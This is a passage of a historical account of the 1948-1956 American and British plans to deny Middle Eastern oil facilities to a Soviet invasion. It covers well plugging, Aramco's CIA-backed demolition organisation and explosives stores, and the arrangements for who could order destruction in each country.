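British officials called well plugging "counter-denial". The Ministry of Fuel and Power discussed it with the Iraq Petroleum Company and Anglo-Iranian, according to the Foreign Office statement in the State Department report. The ministry concluded that crews could either block each well with a specially made cement plug or "junk" it with scrap metal, sand and cement. Both companies stressed that this would take a long time. Large gangs of men would need training, and local employees would notice something unusual as soon as anyone began assembling stores at the wells. Most preparation would therefore have to wait for the emergency, when there would be no time for it.

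The main technical objection to plugging was that an enemy with rigs could drill new wells into the same reservoir. The British therefore thought plugging was pointless unless crews also collected and destroyed all the drilling equipment in the fields. Their plans for Iraq did not cover the heavy rigs, because these were scattered and there were no troops to spare. Even if troops had been available, the enemy could have brought rigs over from Iran, where the British could make no preparations after nationalization. The Chiefs of Staff refused to authorize plugging plans for Iraq on these grounds. They also did not want to weaken the main defence in the Levant, on the eastern Mediterranean, by sending large numbers of men to guard and plug wells.

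The Soviets could have drilled new wells, which is a strong argument against plugging as a way to keep oil from the enemy. They would probably have needed months to match the old rate of production, but an occupying army did not need that much oil. The argument is weaker against plugging as a way to save oil for after the war. At first there would have been far fewer new wells than old ones, so a retreating army would have had fewer wells to set on fire and would have done less harm.

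The British position was also a little inconsistent. The planners were sure that a retreating enemy would wreck everything in Iraq, so they had good reason to fear for any wells they left open.

In early 1953 the State Department wanted to reconsider plugging wells in Saudi Arabia and the Gulf sheikhdoms, mainly because the British decision meant that nobody would plug those in Iran and Iraq. This was a sound reason if the aim was to deprive the Soviet army of crude oil, since the army could get all it needed from Kirkuk. Plugging the Saudi wells would still protect the Saudi reservoirs, whatever happened in Iraq.

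By August the department wanted the government to help with plugging only when a company asked. According to the National Security Council progress report, the department thought that the companies and host governments had the main interest in protecting the reserves, and that such a large job could threaten the secrecy of the whole project. The United States could also keep fuel and equipment from the enemy without plugging any wells.

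In early 1952 all the oil companies told a visiting American mission that they could easily explain well plugging to the local governments if word got out. Aramco could present it as a precaution that served both the company and the Saudis, which it could hardly do with explosives under a refinery. When Aramco stopped preparing to disable surface facilities that March, it was still willing to plan for plugging wells. The British, however, doubted that Iraqi officials would see a difference between plugging wells and demolishing surface facilities.

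### The estimates compared

The 1952 mission collected the companies' own figures for surface denial, and the British supplied their figures for Iraq that September. The table lists these alongside the estimates for plugging wells.

| Task and place | Time needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Surface denial, any field (National Security Council, 1948) | A few hours | Crews and materials already on the spot |
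| Surface denial, Saudi Arabia (Aramco, 1952) | 48 hours | 24 hours to brief staff and 24 to act, if enough staff were available |
| Surface denial, Bahrain (Bahrain Petroleum, 1952) | 24 to 48 hours | 100 men with no earlier briefing |
| Surface denial, Iraq (British plan, 1952) | 24 hours in full, 6 hours for the more vital parts | Counted from the arrival of troops at each target |
| Well plugging (National Security Council, 1948) | 30 to 60 days | Staff and equipment that might reasonably be available |
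| Well plugging (Everly, on the 1953 review) | A week or more | Not specified |

The 1948 estimate of a "few hours" rose to a day or two once engineers had studied the actual plants. The figures are not strictly comparable because they have different starting points. The British estimate excludes the journey to the target by road or air, while Aramco's excludes the time two governments would need to consult each other. Aramco also would not commit itself on how many staff would be available, and the companies said they could not guarantee success without military protection. Kuwait's plans were much less detailed than the others at the time of the visit, and Qatar had none.

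### Setting the work against a Soviet advance

In January 1953, four years after Truman approved the policy, the State Department told the Defense Department that the denial plans still had to be matched to the best available estimates of a Soviet advance into Arabia. The National Security Council had made a very broad forecast in November 1948 that Soviet forces could reach Cairo in about six months.

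Cairo is about 1,650 kilometres in a straight line from the Soviet border at Julfa, in north-western Iran, so the forecast implies an average advance of about 9 kilometres a day. The advance to the oil fields would probably have been faster, since, as Rosenberg found, American planners expected them to be the first Soviet objective. A mechanized army that met little resistance might have covered 50 kilometres a day.

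| Pace of advance | Soviet arrival at Kirkuk (400 km from Julfa) | Soviet arrival at Dhahran (1,500 km from Julfa) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 km a day | About 44 days | About 167 days |
| 50 km a day | 8 days | 30 days |

Crews at Aramco and Kirkuk could have finished surface denial at either pace of Soviet advance, provided they had their orders, materials and people. At the slower pace, Aramco could also have plugged all its wells, but it would have been close at Kirkuk. At the faster pace, crews at Kirkuk could not have plugged a whole field in the time given in NSC 26, and Aramco could have done so only by starting on the first day of the war and working at the most optimistic rate.

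The Secretary of State was unlikely to give the order on the first day. If he had waited until Soviet troops entered Basra, about 500 kilometres from Dhahran, an advance of 50 kilometres a day would have given Aramco ten days. Its staff could have dealt with the refinery, the stocks and the pumps in the first two. If plugging started at once and went at an even rate, they could have sealed between a sixth and a third of the wells before the Soviets arrived. If plugging really took only a week, they might have sealed nearly all of them.

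An airborne attack would have left much less time. Captain Kelly had this danger in mind in 1947 when he asked for naval forces that could reach the Gulf within hours. Under Aramco's 48-hour schedule, staff would still have been in briefings if paratroops landed on the first day, and at best only the "crash conditions" list could have been carried out.

The British thought they could count on little more than 24 hours in Iraq, less than this arithmetic suggests, partly because they expected the Soviets to advance quickly and partly because they expected the Iraqi authorities to intervene. The Iraq Petroleum Company had faced such interference during the Second World War. Troops and company staff completed some denial tasks but put others off until enemy forces were close. In places without troops, the Iraqis posted guards on the installations and kept British staff under surveillance, so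 the work was never done.

The British made no military plans for the Gulf sheikhdoms, partly because they expected the Russian threat to take longer to develop there.

### Would it have worked?

Most people who examined surface denial closely thought it was technically sound. The American report to the London talks praised the companies' plans as the most perfected ever made before a war. Weathers told Everly and Crumpley that "we knew it would work". In 1956 a Foreign Office official told the Chiefs of Staff Committee that an American expert had visited Iran and found the British plans for surface denial there technically sound. These opinions were informed, but much of the praise came from people who had helped prepare the plans.

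The more serious doubts were about whether crews would get the chance to act. According to Everly and Crumpley, General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said at a meeting in 1950 that the wells would be plugged but doubted that the refineries would be destroyed before the evacuation. Judging by the time estimates alone, the refineries were more likely to be destroyed than the wells were to be plugged. Bradley's remark makes more sense if he doubted that anyone would still be there to destroy the refineries, since the demolition was left to the last British and American staff, who might be ordered to evacuate first.

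Air Force representatives at the same meeting were confident that bombers could easily destroy the refineries instead. British officers were less sure, because German refineries had been hard to knock out with conventional bombs during the Second World War.

Successful demolition would also have mattered less than the planners of 1948 supposed. NSC 176, a National Security Council paper, called it unlikely that the Soviet Union could use Middle Eastern oil for general wartime operations outside the region. The paper did not explain why, but transport is the likely reason. No pipeline ran from the Gulf to the Soviet Union, and Allied navies could have stopped tankers.

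A Soviet army pushing on from Iraq towards the Mediterranean and Suez would have needed large amounts of petrol and diesel, and captured stocks would have saved it from hauling fuel all the way from home. Burning or draining those stocks was among the quickest jobs in the plan and probably the most valuable, followed by stopping the refineries from making more. But Everly judges that the refinery at Abadan in Iran could probably have met a Soviet invasion's fuel needs by itself. If so, even a perfect demolition in Saudi Arabia would have made little difference to the Soviet advance unless the British also disabled Abadan.

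NSC 176 gave as much weight to saving the oil for later Western use as to denying it to the Soviet Union. Saving it depended mainly on plugging the wells, since surface demolition could do little to preserve the oil, so plugging stayed in the plans wherever the United States was responsible for denial. In Saudi Arabia, there might have been time to do much of the plugging if the order came early. Nobody planned to plug wells in Iraq or Iran, which the Soviet army would have reached first.

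## Explosives, trained staff and undercover agents inside the oil companies

NSC 26/2 had called for placing demolition materials in the oil fields and training company staff to use them. Officials came closest to doing this at Aramco. By the spring of 1951 the company had picked hundreds of employees for particular tasks, and the CIA was presenting the arrangement to other companies as a model.

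### How the CIA approached Aramco

The State Department coordinated the policy, but the CIA seems to have done most of the practical work with the companies. Everly, who used British and American files, calls the agency the driving force of the operation. He writes that it organized the companies, came up with plans, supplied explosives and spied on some of the firms it was working with.

The American papers reveal less. Before releasing the State Department's record of the September 1952 talks in London, declassifiers removed what was probably an agency's name from the list of attendees. They left in the name of the CIA's George Prussing, who briefed the meeting on technical developments. The National Security Council's later policy paper, *Protection and Conservation of Middle East Oil Resources and Facilities* (1957), known as NSC 5714, refers explicitly to "material delivered by the Central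 Intelligence Agency" for operations in the Gulf sheikhdoms.

The CIA went first to Terry Duce, Aramco's vice president for government relations. Duce had worked for the federal Petroleum Administration during the Second World War and knew Washington well. Allen Dulles, who later became director of the CIA, was a frequent guest at his house. According to Everly, Duce wore a black beret and loved espionage.

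Aramco gave the agency advice on plugging wells and disabling refineries and, through Duce, volunteered its own employees to do the work. The company was willing to consider having them inducted into the armed forces if the order came. Aramco and American officials hoped that military status would save captured employees from execution as saboteurs.

It is not clear when this happened. Everly writes that the CIA approached Duce immediately after the policy was set, but also that Aramco agreed to help in 1948, before Truman had approved anything. The earlier date is possible, because the National Security Council staff had proposed in August 1948 to approach a few key officials in each company, and somebody may have started without waiting for the president.

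Accounts of Aramco's attitude differ too. Everly says the company threw itself into the effort. Parker Hart, the consul general at Dhahran, remembered more reluctance. He told Everly and Crumpley that the top executives he dealt with were not enthusiastic about blowing up their own equipment and wanted to inform the Saudi king. Hart understood that everyone should keep quiet until they knew whether the plan would work. Both accounts may be right, since offering help in Washington was much easier than running a concession in Saudi Arabia while hiding a demolition plan from the government that had granted it.

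### The organization Prussing described

On 1 May 1951 Prussing briefed two British diplomatic and military officials at the State Department, hoping to convince them that they needed the CIA's help with their own plans. He gave them their first detailed account of what Aramco had done. The following figures come from Everly, who took them from British notes of the briefing.

Aramco had organized the plan around its three administrative districts in Saudi Arabia and had earmarked 645 employees to take part. These apparently included 45 senior people who were "fully in the picture". Most of the others knew only about their own jobs.

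Giving each person a single task limited what anyone could reveal. An employee who knew only that his job was to disable one pump in an emergency could not have told the Saudi authorities about the refinery, the wells or the other districts, and he might not have known who else was involved. If he talked, the company could have passed off his instructions as a local precaution. Single tasks must also have been easier to teach.

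But the protection was far from complete. Refinery and pipeline workers do not normally learn to use military explosives, and an employee who was taught to do so could have guessed much of the purpose. As Aramco trained more people, more of them could discuss what they had been taught. According to the National Security Council progress report of August 1953, the company itself thought by early 1952 that its planning and explosives training had made disclosure very likely.

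Still, there is some evidence that ordinary staff did not learn the secret. Mike Ameen had been a young officer in the Marine task force that was to destroy oil installations in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, and he joined Aramco in 1953. He told Everly and Crumpley that his co-workers were shocked and could not believe it when he described the Marines' mission. That was a different plan, but they would probably have been less surprised if they had known that their own company had a similar one.

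### The five agents

Prussing also told the British that the CIA had placed five undercover agents inside Aramco. They held ordinary jobs, such as storekeeper and assistant to the general manager, and were to report on the progress of the company's preparations and anything likely to disrupt them. Outside the CIA, only one Aramco executive and one State Department official knew what the agents really did.

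The two jobs Everly mentions were well suited to an informant. A storekeeper could have seen what supplies arrived and whether anyone moved them, and a general manager's assistant could have learned early if the management was having doubts. IranWire instead describes a scheme in which company employees and undercover CIA operatives would sabotage the oil facilities. The agents may well have helped if war had come, but the duties Prussing described were those of informants.

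The CIA placed informants inside Aramco, even though the company had volunteered its staff, because Hart had to check on its preparations and could not have inspected storerooms or read internal correspondence every week without people asking why. If the Aramco managers who did not know about the informants had found out, the agency could have lost the cooperation on which the plan depended.

### How firm was the organization?

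Prussing was promoting the Aramco plan, so his figures should be treated with some caution. They probably show how many people the company had assigned on paper rather than how many would have turned up. The State Department reported in March 1953 that it had not been possible to form "company organizations" to carry out denial, partly for security reasons and partly because the companies would not agree. An official would instead ask employees to volunteer as individuals when the time came.

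This is hard to reconcile with a force of 645 people who each had a task. Aramco had stopped its surface planning in the field in 1952, so part of the organization may have lapsed by then. The company may also have matched names to jobs without ever accepting a formal duty to carry out the plan. The State Department admitted that volunteers might be less effective than the trained, established organizations it had first wanted.

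The change also made Aramco's binders of instructions more important. Bill Otto, a former Army bomb disposal expert who managed the denial plan at Aramco, helped work out the details. He told Everly that the programme "didn't have any meat to it" before they wrote them out, and that the CIA was happy to have someone else do it.

In late 1951 Prussing took Otto and a few other Aramco employees on a picnic in the desert, where they discussed the plan. Otto remembered that the refinery explosions were supposed to work like a string of firecrackers, each setting off the next. This sounds less selective than the official policy, though he may have meant only the order in which the charges would go off.

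Aramco had divided the plan among hundreds of people so that no ordinary participant could give it away. But it also recorded the details in binders, and a single stolen binder could have revealed far more than an indiscreet pump operator.

### Hiding the explosives

By late 1951, according to Everly, a handful of Aramco's American employees had stored 20,000 pounds of dynamite and plastic explosives for the demolitions. They could do so without arousing suspicion because the company normally used explosives in its work. The National Security Council had this cover in mind when it called for placing materials in the fields in amounts that would not attract attention.

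Twenty thousand pounds of explosives, or about nine metric tons, was small enough for an oil company to have brought in with its ordinary freight over several months. The State Department reported that the explosives were in three magazines, or secure stores, in the oil fields. There may have been one for each district, but the department did not say so.

The cover explained the amount of explosives better than it explained the type. Oil companies normally kept dynamite in their magazines, but Prussing had told the British that the CIA had imported military-grade explosives shaped to fit particular parts, and that the plan also called for flamethrowers and special grenades. A Saudi inspector who found any of these would have had good reason to ask why an oil company needed them. When Aramco asked the government to take the materials away in July 1952, it called them "special explosives",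 presumably to distinguish them from its own.

Equipment for plugging wells was much easier to explain, because drillers routinely use it and it could be kept in the open. The CIA's plans included cement trucks, and by January 1953 additional cementing equipment had reached Saudi Arabia. By then the State Department had asked the companies to consider buying the extra equipment and using it in their normal operations, which would have improved the cover further and saved the government some money.

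The explosives were difficult to move once they were in place. In September 1952 American officials told the British that taking them off Aramco's property seemed riskier than leaving them there. The only other place to store them was the American airfield at Dhahran, which had no room. The government had not answered Aramco, and by January 1953 nobody had suggested a secure way to remove them.

### Hart's few crates and Otto's ten tons

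The men who knew the programme first-hand remembered the stockpile very differently. Hart told Everly and Crumpley that CIA technicians had secretly moved explosives into Saudi Arabia in about 1949 or 1950. He said they buried only a small amount, perhaps a few crates, in the desert as a kind of trial. "Then they stood back and began to shake their heads," he said. They had realized they could not import large quantities and hide them from the nomadic Bedouin.

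L. T. Weathers, Aramco's coordinator for the plan, told the same reporters that the company had plenty of explosives stockpiled, but he declined to give details. Otto later told Everly in an interview that he had the job of destroying ten tons of explosives when the programme ended, the same amount as the 20,000 pounds in store in 1951.

Records from the time support Weathers and Otto. In March 1953 the State Department reported that the magazines held enough explosives for the demolition plans for the producing areas and the refinery. The department might have wanted to present its progress favorably, but it also reported that Aramco's management had become concerned about having the explosives on company property. Aramco asked the government to remove them, which it is very unlikely to have done if they did not exist.

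Hart may have been describing an earlier stage. If the trial in the desert failed, the CIA had good reason to use Aramco's explosives stores instead. Bedouin herders might have noticed strangers burying crates, but one more delivery of explosives to the company would not have looked odd.

The dates do not entirely support this. Hart, who was supposed to check that the materials were there, stayed in Dhahran until August 1951, and Prussing had told the British three months earlier that the explosives were already in bunkers on Aramco's property. Perhaps the CIA had stopped telling Hart about them, or Prussing exaggerated. Hart was also 85 when he gave the interview, and he may have remembered the failed trial better than what came after it.

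Everly also gives two different contexts for Hart's remark "You'd never get away with it." In the 1996 article, it refers to bringing in large quantities of explosives unseen. In 2016, Everly presents it as advice to the State Department about the risk of a leak when Aramco withdrew in 1952. Everly describes Hart as consul general at the time, but Hart said he had left the year before. The 1996 version is closer to the interview and fits the dates better.

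Hart was also fairly certain that the plan was dropped soon after he left, and believed that his successor, Max Bishop, had helped end it. Bishop told him in the mid-1950s that he thought it "a lousy idea". But in February 1952 the consul general at Dhahran, presumably Bishop, found the Saudi plans adequate as long as the company kept them up to date.

### Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar

After Prussing's briefing, J. A. Beckett, the petroleum attaché at the British Embassy in Washington, cabled London that Aramco and the CIA had "developed a satisfactory modus operandi" and were very eager to extend it to the remaining fields. Britain agreed to let Prussing introduce similar plans in Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar, provided it kept control of the final order in Kuwait and Qatar.

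In June 1951 Prussing met representatives of the Iraq, Kuwait and Bahrain oil companies at the Ministry of Fuel and Power in London. He went through the Aramco plan and offered to advise the companies on their own plans, and they accepted. According to the British notes that Everly found, he told them, "Security now is more important than the success of any operations." Prussing was in charge of the operations, but his statement matched what both governments were telling their officials.

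The Aramco model was hard to apply in the sheikhdoms because far more of the staff there were British than American. The Americans asked Britain to help screen the British employees they wanted to bring into the plans. In January 1952 a Mr Thomas left England to join the British Resident's staff in Bahrain as a second secretary. According to the Foreign Office statement in the State Department's report, he was to deal with the security of both American and British personnel in all three territories and liaise with the oil companies on denial.

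When the American mission visited in early 1952, Bahrain Petroleum had nearly finished its plans for surface facilities, along the same lines as Aramco's. Kuwait Oil agreed to reorganize its sketchier plans in the same way, and in April said it would finish them within two months. In September, Prussing said at the London talks that he was still dissatisfied with progress in Qatar, and the two governments agreed to raise this with the Iraq Petroleum Company.

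The State Department summed up the position as of 10 January 1953, four years to the day after NSC 26/2 became policy.

| Country | Surface plans | Explosives | Extra cementing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Not complete for every facility; Aramco had stopped field work | In three magazines, enough for the producing areas and refinery; none at pipeline stations | In the field |
| Bahrain | Complete | Not yet delivered | In the field |
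| Kuwait | Complete | Bought, but waiting for shipping instructions from the field | None requested |
| Qatar | Expected during 1953, after a shortage of technical staff | Bought, but the department lacked detailed packing requirements | None requested |

In its entry for Bahrain, the department reported in one paragraph that the explosives were on their way and in another that they were still awaiting shipment. Officials had told the British in September that the supplies for both Bahrain and Kuwait were ready to leave the United States, so in either case shipment had been delayed by several months.

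The United States was therefore not fully prepared in any country. Saudi Arabia had the explosives, but its plans were going out of date. Bahrain and Kuwait had finished plans but no American supplies to carry them out. NSC 5714 refers to material delivered by the CIA, which suggests that some of these supplies had arrived by 1957, although officials wrote of "any" such material and did not list it.

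Prussing remained involved for several more years. According to Everly, Prussing inspected the oil fields and plans in Iran in 1956. He is probably the unnamed American expert whose visit came up at a British Chiefs of Staff Committee meeting that year. Otto then went to help the British rework their plan for Iran.

### Explosives under the beds at Tapline

The Trans-Arabian Pipeline, or Tapline, was a gap in the Saudi preparations. In March 1953 the State Department reported that security concerns had ruled out storing explosives at the pumping stations. Instead, aircraft could carry explosives from an existing stock to some of the stations in an emergency. This avoided the risk of discovery but made the plan depend on finding a free aircraft and a usable landing strip at the start of a war.

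The arrangement seems to have changed a year later. William Chandler, then a vice president of Tapline, the company that ran the pipeline, told Everly that an Aramco executive called him in early 1954 to say he would be briefed on a "special program". Tapline then trained its supervisors to use plastic explosives on key valves in the pumps. They kept the explosives in footlockers under their beds.

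Keeping explosives in a footlocker under the bed was a crude substitute for a proper explosives store, but it made some sense at a remote station. The supervisor could reach them at any hour, and servants or visitors were less likely to look there than in a shed. The amounts must have been small, but the arrangement was still dangerous, and a single theft could have exposed the programme.

Chandler's account is surprising because of its date. In December 1953 the National Security Council's planning staff wrote in NSC 176 that the United States could no longer do denial planning in Saudi Arabia, because Aramco would not cooperate without the Saudi government's agreement. Chandler, however, said that Aramco had resumed cooperating, at least to some extent. The pipeline may have been a limited exception, as it needed only a few supervisors and valves. Otto's recollection of later removing explosives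 from under the beds supports Chandler's main point.

Chandler said the staff went along with the programme because patriotism was strong after the war, and that nobody complained. He also called the programme "something we were ordered to do", although the oil companies had told the State Department that they had no right to order employees to take part in denial. He was relieved when Otto took the explosives away, because the Saudis thought of the pipeline as theirs and would have been furious to learn about the plan.

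## Who could give the order to destroy

The US Secretary of State could order Aramco's demolition plan in Saudi Arabia to begin. Under NSC 26, the National Security Council staff's paper of August 1948, the Secretary could give orders in the other oil countries only where Britain agreed that the United States should have the main responsibility. The two governments therefore had to agree who would prepare the demolition in each country, who would carry it out and who could order it to begin.

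### How the two governments divided the region

British and American officials began their talks in October 1950. They probably agreed at the first meetings that each government would consult the other before destroying anything, since a draft policy that the National Security Council considered in December 1953 dates that agreement to 1950. The division of countries followed in the spring. The State Department dates it to May 1951, while a British statement attached to its report says April. Prussing's briefing in Washington was on 1 May, and the talks may have run across both months.

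Britain took responsibility for planning and carrying out the destruction of oil facilities in Iran and Iraq, and the United States did the same in Saudi Arabia and the three Gulf sheikhdoms. The final order would come from the country whose nationals had the largest financial interest in the operating company.

| Country | Planned and carried out by | Final order from | Largest financial interest |
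|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | United States | United States | American |
| Bahrain | United States | United States | American |
| Kuwait | United States | Britain | None: British and American owners had half each |
| Qatar | United States | Britain | Unclear: British, Anglo-Dutch, French and American groups had equal shares |
| Iraq | Britain | Britain | Unclear, as in Qatar |
| Iran | Britain | Britain; after nationalization, the two governments together | British, until nationalization |

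The rule about financial interest settled who would give the order only where one country owned all or most of the company. It could not have settled the question in Kuwait, and in Qatar Britain could claim the largest share only by counting the British part of the Anglo-Dutch holding. Britain's treaties with the sheikhs probably mattered more. Britain had insisted on controlling the order in Kuwait and Qatar before it would let Prussing work there. According to Everly, the two governments put off the decision on Bahrain in 1951, although Britain was inclined to leave it to the Americans. By September 1952 officials on both sides assumed that the Americans would give the order there.

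In Kuwait and Qatar, the United States was responsible for carrying out the demolition but could not give the order to start it. Britain also dealt with the rulers in all three sheikhdoms. D. P. Reilly of the Foreign Office later gave the Americans practical reasons for this arrangement. British plans for Iran and Iraq had relied on enrolling civilians in the armed forces and withdrawing them with the last troops, and Britain had no troops to spare for the Gulf.

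### How an order would have reached Bahrain

Bahrain had the most roundabout procedure. The minutes of talks held in London in September 1952, which the State Department attached to its report, give most of the steps:

1. The two governments would consult each other. For Iraq, officials named two channels in Washington: the British Embassy would talk to the State Department, and the British Joint Services Mission to the Defense Department. They would probably have used the same channels for Bahrain.
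2. The Secretary of State, acting for the President, would authorize the demolition.
3. The State Department would inform the consul general at Dhahran, on the Saudi mainland opposite Bahrain.
4. The consul general would tell the British Political Resident, the senior British official in the Gulf, who was based in Bahrain. The Foreign Office might also tell the Resident directly, if the State Department asked it to.
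5. The senior local representative of each government would tell his own nationals at the company that it was their duty to cooperate. Ideally a British and an American officer would be in the company's office, at least nominally directing the work.
6. Employees who volunteered would begin the demolition.

An American decision about an American-owned refinery thus had to go through a British official before anyone could act on it. This made sense because Britain controlled Bahrain's foreign relations, and the company had told a visiting American mission that it needed only an instruction from the British government. But it added a step that could fail. A direct message from London would have guarded against a breakdown at Dhahran, so it is odd that officials said only that this "might" happen.

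Everly writes that by late 1951 the CIA had arranged a channel for the Secretary of State to send the demolition order to a boat off the Saudi coast. The channel would presumably have worked even if communications on land had broken down.

Everywhere, the order to destroy had to fit with the order to evacuate, because the last staff to leave would carry out the demolition. In the sheikhdoms, the Political Resident was responsible for getting American and British citizens to the shore. Officials in London wanted the two orders coordinated, and the Americans could see this as an argument for giving the British the whole job.

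### What each side wanted in September 1952

The American officials had come to London to propose that Britain take over the planning and execution of denial in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar. Their case was fairly strong, because most of the volunteers would be British and Britain's agreements with the oil companies allowed it to take oil products and control installations in an emergency. The Americans suggested that British volunteers would be acting out of patriotism and on the basis of Britain's treaty rights.

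The United States would have kept a say in the decision and its close contact with the companies. Britain would have taken on supervising the companies, checking the explosives from time to time and handling the consequences with the sheikhs.

The British did not reject the idea and described how it would work. After consulting Washington, ministers would let the British Defence Coordination Committee (Middle East), a regional body of senior commanders and officials, decide when to act. The Political Resident would have standing instructions to carry out the committee's orders. This would have removed the State Department and the Dhahran consulate from the last stage, when time mattered most.

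An air attack on the Abadan refinery would almost certainly kill many people, and Britain wanted the United States to accept joint responsibility for the effects of denial there and elsewhere. The State Department had declined in April 1952, saying that a formal agreement was unnecessary because all the Allies would share responsibility in a war. The Foreign Office pointed out that the governments might have to decide whether to bomb Abadan while Iran was neutral, and in that case Britain would have wanted the American commitment in writing.

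The 1951 arrangement had required only "inter-governmental coordination". Both delegations now recommended that each government seek the other's agreement before authorizing denial in its own area, and that each simplify its procedure for doing so as far as possible.

For Iraq, the British promised only to make every effort to consult Washington, warning that an enemy advance might leave no time. When the Americans raised the point again, the British noted the American wish to be consulted "if humanly possible". The Americans therefore had no veto in Iraq. It is doubtful that the stricter rule ever took effect elsewhere, since the National Security Council's draft of December 1953 still referred to "mutual consultation" under the agreement of 1950.

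The officials hoped that an Allied command in the Middle East would solve much of the problem. The two governments could delegate the decision to it early in a war, subject to political safeguards, and it would have its own section of oil experts. The officials also thought that a Combined Chiefs of Staff, or something like it, would probably exist soon after war broke out, but they refused to base firm arrangements on either body. The Middle East Defence Organization, which Western governments were then discussing, was never created.

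The proposed transfer of planning for the sheikhdoms to Britain also stalled. The US Joint Chiefs supported it in April 1953, and by August the British had said informally that they would consider it. Three years later, according to minutes of the Chiefs of Staff Committee in London, Britain still would not take over the planning until the two governments had agreed on financial and other responsibilities. The committee also recorded the large number of Americans now employed in Iran as an added reason for the United States to accept responsibility for denial there.

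### State and Defense disagree

American officials had meanwhile begun to argue among themselves about who should run the scheme. On 19 January 1953, the day before President Eisenhower took office, Acting Secretary of State H. Freeman Matthews argued in a letter to the outgoing defense secretary, Robert Lovett, that the technical plans were substantially complete and the remaining problems were mostly military. Someone still had to match the plans to the speed of a Soviet advance and the Allies' own wartime need for Gulf oil, coordinate demolition with evacuation, protect the civilian volunteers from a hostile population or approaching troops, and prepare air attacks in case the volunteers failed. The State Department had neither the information nor the forces for most of this.

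Matthews offered Lovett several options. At a minimum, Defense would provide space and staff at the Dhahran air base to keep Aramco's plans current. At most, the National Security Council would give Defense primary responsibility for the project, or the project would become part of its war plans. The most urgent request was for use of the base and a munitions officer.

Frank Nash, an assistant secretary of defense, replied on 13 April, passing on the views of the Joint Chiefs and agreeing with them. The National Security Council's progress report of August 1953 summarizes their answers. They would make facilities at Dhahran available, although these were barely adequate for the base's main mission. They suggested calling up, "at the appropriate time", a qualified reservist who already worked for Aramco, instead of assigning an officer to work with the company's technicians. They saw no need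 for a larger Defense role. In September 1948 they had accepted that the job generally belonged to the State Department, because it involved negotiations with governments and commercially run oil fields, and they still thought it sound for Aramco's staff to carry out the plan.

The Joint Chiefs had a point about diplomacy, since no general could settle with the sheikhs or the oil companies what a demolition order would mean for their contracts. Their answer on Aramco was much weaker. The scheme relied on Aramco's staff, but the company had stopped its surface planning more than a year earlier, and the State Department had told Defense so. Even if the scheme was sound in principle, there might have been nobody to carry it out.

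Calling up a reservist was a clever way to provide an officer without sending one, but it did not meet the State Department's or the companies' needs very well. The State Department wanted a specialist to keep the plans current in peacetime, which a man called up in an emergency could not do. The companies wanted an officer present partly because they thought they would have a clearer legal claim to compensation if a field commander had ordered the destruction, but an Aramco employee who had just put on a uniform might not have convinced a court.

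On 9 July the State Department made a new proposal. Groups from several agencies would continue planning in Washington, and the Secretary of Defense would be responsible for carrying out the plans after consulting the Secretary of State. The two departments would agree on the basic arrangements in advance. In August the State Department suggested that Defense also lead the technical planning. It argued that denial would be a military or paramilitary operation in the face of an attack, and that Britain had given the job to its armed forces from the start.

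The dispute reached the National Security Council in December. According to Everly, Walter Bedell Smith, the second-ranking official at the State Department, told the Council that he understood the military's reluctance, but that denial in Saudi Arabia was inevitably the military's job. Allen Dulles, who had succeeded Smith as CIA director, agreed that the military would carry out anything done there on the first day of a war. The Defense Department expected to be short of troops and would not commit to demolition on the ground. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, concluded that the most they could hope for was for Aramco and CIA experts to do the work with some military protection.

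The draft policy before the Council would have made Defense responsible for both planning and carrying out the demolitions in Saudi Arabia, but only after the Saudi government had agreed to the programme. Nobody had yet asked the Saudis for their consent, so Defense could accept the responsibility in principle without having to provide any troops.

### Ordering too early or too late

If the Allies gave the order too early, perhaps because of a false alarm, they would destroy oil they might have kept, and do so in a friendly or neutral country. But Soviet troops would capture the fuel and the refineries if the Allies waited too long, or local guards would stop the demolition crews, as the Iraqis had done in the Second World War.

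Most of the American procedure guarded against destroying the facilities too early. The Secretary of State had to apply the last-resort rule and then consult London. The Americans had "considerable doubt" about delegating the decision to a field commander. The rule about financial interest probably also discouraged early destruction, since it gave the power to order it to the country whose investors had the most to lose. British ministers also had to approve denial in principle, but they meant to leave the timing to commanders in the region, who would know sooner how close the enemy was. Those commanders might also have cared more about the next battle than about the oil the West would need a year later.

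The difference between the two procedures made some sense given the distances. The British expected to have little more than a day in Iraq, and consulting Washington by telegram could easily have taken all of it. In Saudi Arabia, an advance of 50 kilometres a day would have left about ten days after the fall of Basra, so the governments could have consulted for two days and still left Aramco's staff enough time to wreck the refinery.

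Kuwait would have left less time for a decision, because Kuwait City is only about 125 kilometres from Basra, or two and a half days at the same pace. If demolition took 24 to 48 hours, as in Bahrain, and the governments waited until Basra fell, they would have had between half a day and a day and a half to agree and get the order through. They would therefore have needed to decide while the Soviet army was still well inside Iraq.

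The officials wanted to keep the sequence of destruction flexible, which would have limited the damage from an early mistake. At the first serious threat, a commander could, for instance, have burned the fuel stocks or disabled a few pumps and left the rest of the refinery until the position was clearer. This flexibility would not have helped with plugging the wells, which took longer.

Destroying the facilities too early would also have been a greater loss than before. By January 1953 production in the areas of American responsibility had doubled since the end of 1948, while Iran's exports had stopped. A refinery destroyed by mistake could not be replaced quickly, so there was a reasonable case for waiting, particularly if aircraft could attack whatever the crews had not reached. But this meant relying heavily on the bombers, and British officers had doubts about them.

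## British plans for Iraq and Iran: troops, bombing and the nuclear option

Britain made its armed forces responsible for denying the oil in Iraq and Iran to the Soviets. In Iraq, army engineers would blow up the installations with help from oil company staff. Britain planned much the same for Iran until 1951, when Iran nationalized its oil and the company's British staff had to leave. Britain then planned to bomb the installations instead, and in 1955 and 1956 it considered using nuclear weapons.

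When British and American officials met in London in September 1952, the plans stood as follows:

| Place | What stood there | British plan |
|---|---|---|
| Kirkuk, Iraq | The Iraq Petroleum Company's main field and the start of its pipelines | Army engineers with company volunteers |
| K2 and K3, Iraq | Pumping stations on the pipelines to the Mediterranean | Army engineers with company volunteers |
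| Khanaqin and Alwand, Iraq | Oil installations and a refinery near the Iranian border | Army engineers with company volunteers |
| Basra, Iraq | A new plant that had recently started work | "Interdiction" |
| Kermanshah and Naft-i-Shah, Iran | Small installations in the west of the country | Air attack |
| Abadan, Iran | The largest refinery in the world, then idle | Air attack |

Interdiction normally means cutting the routes to and from a place, often by bombing. The Foreign Office did not explain how Britain would do this at Basra.

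### Engineers and oilmen in Iraq

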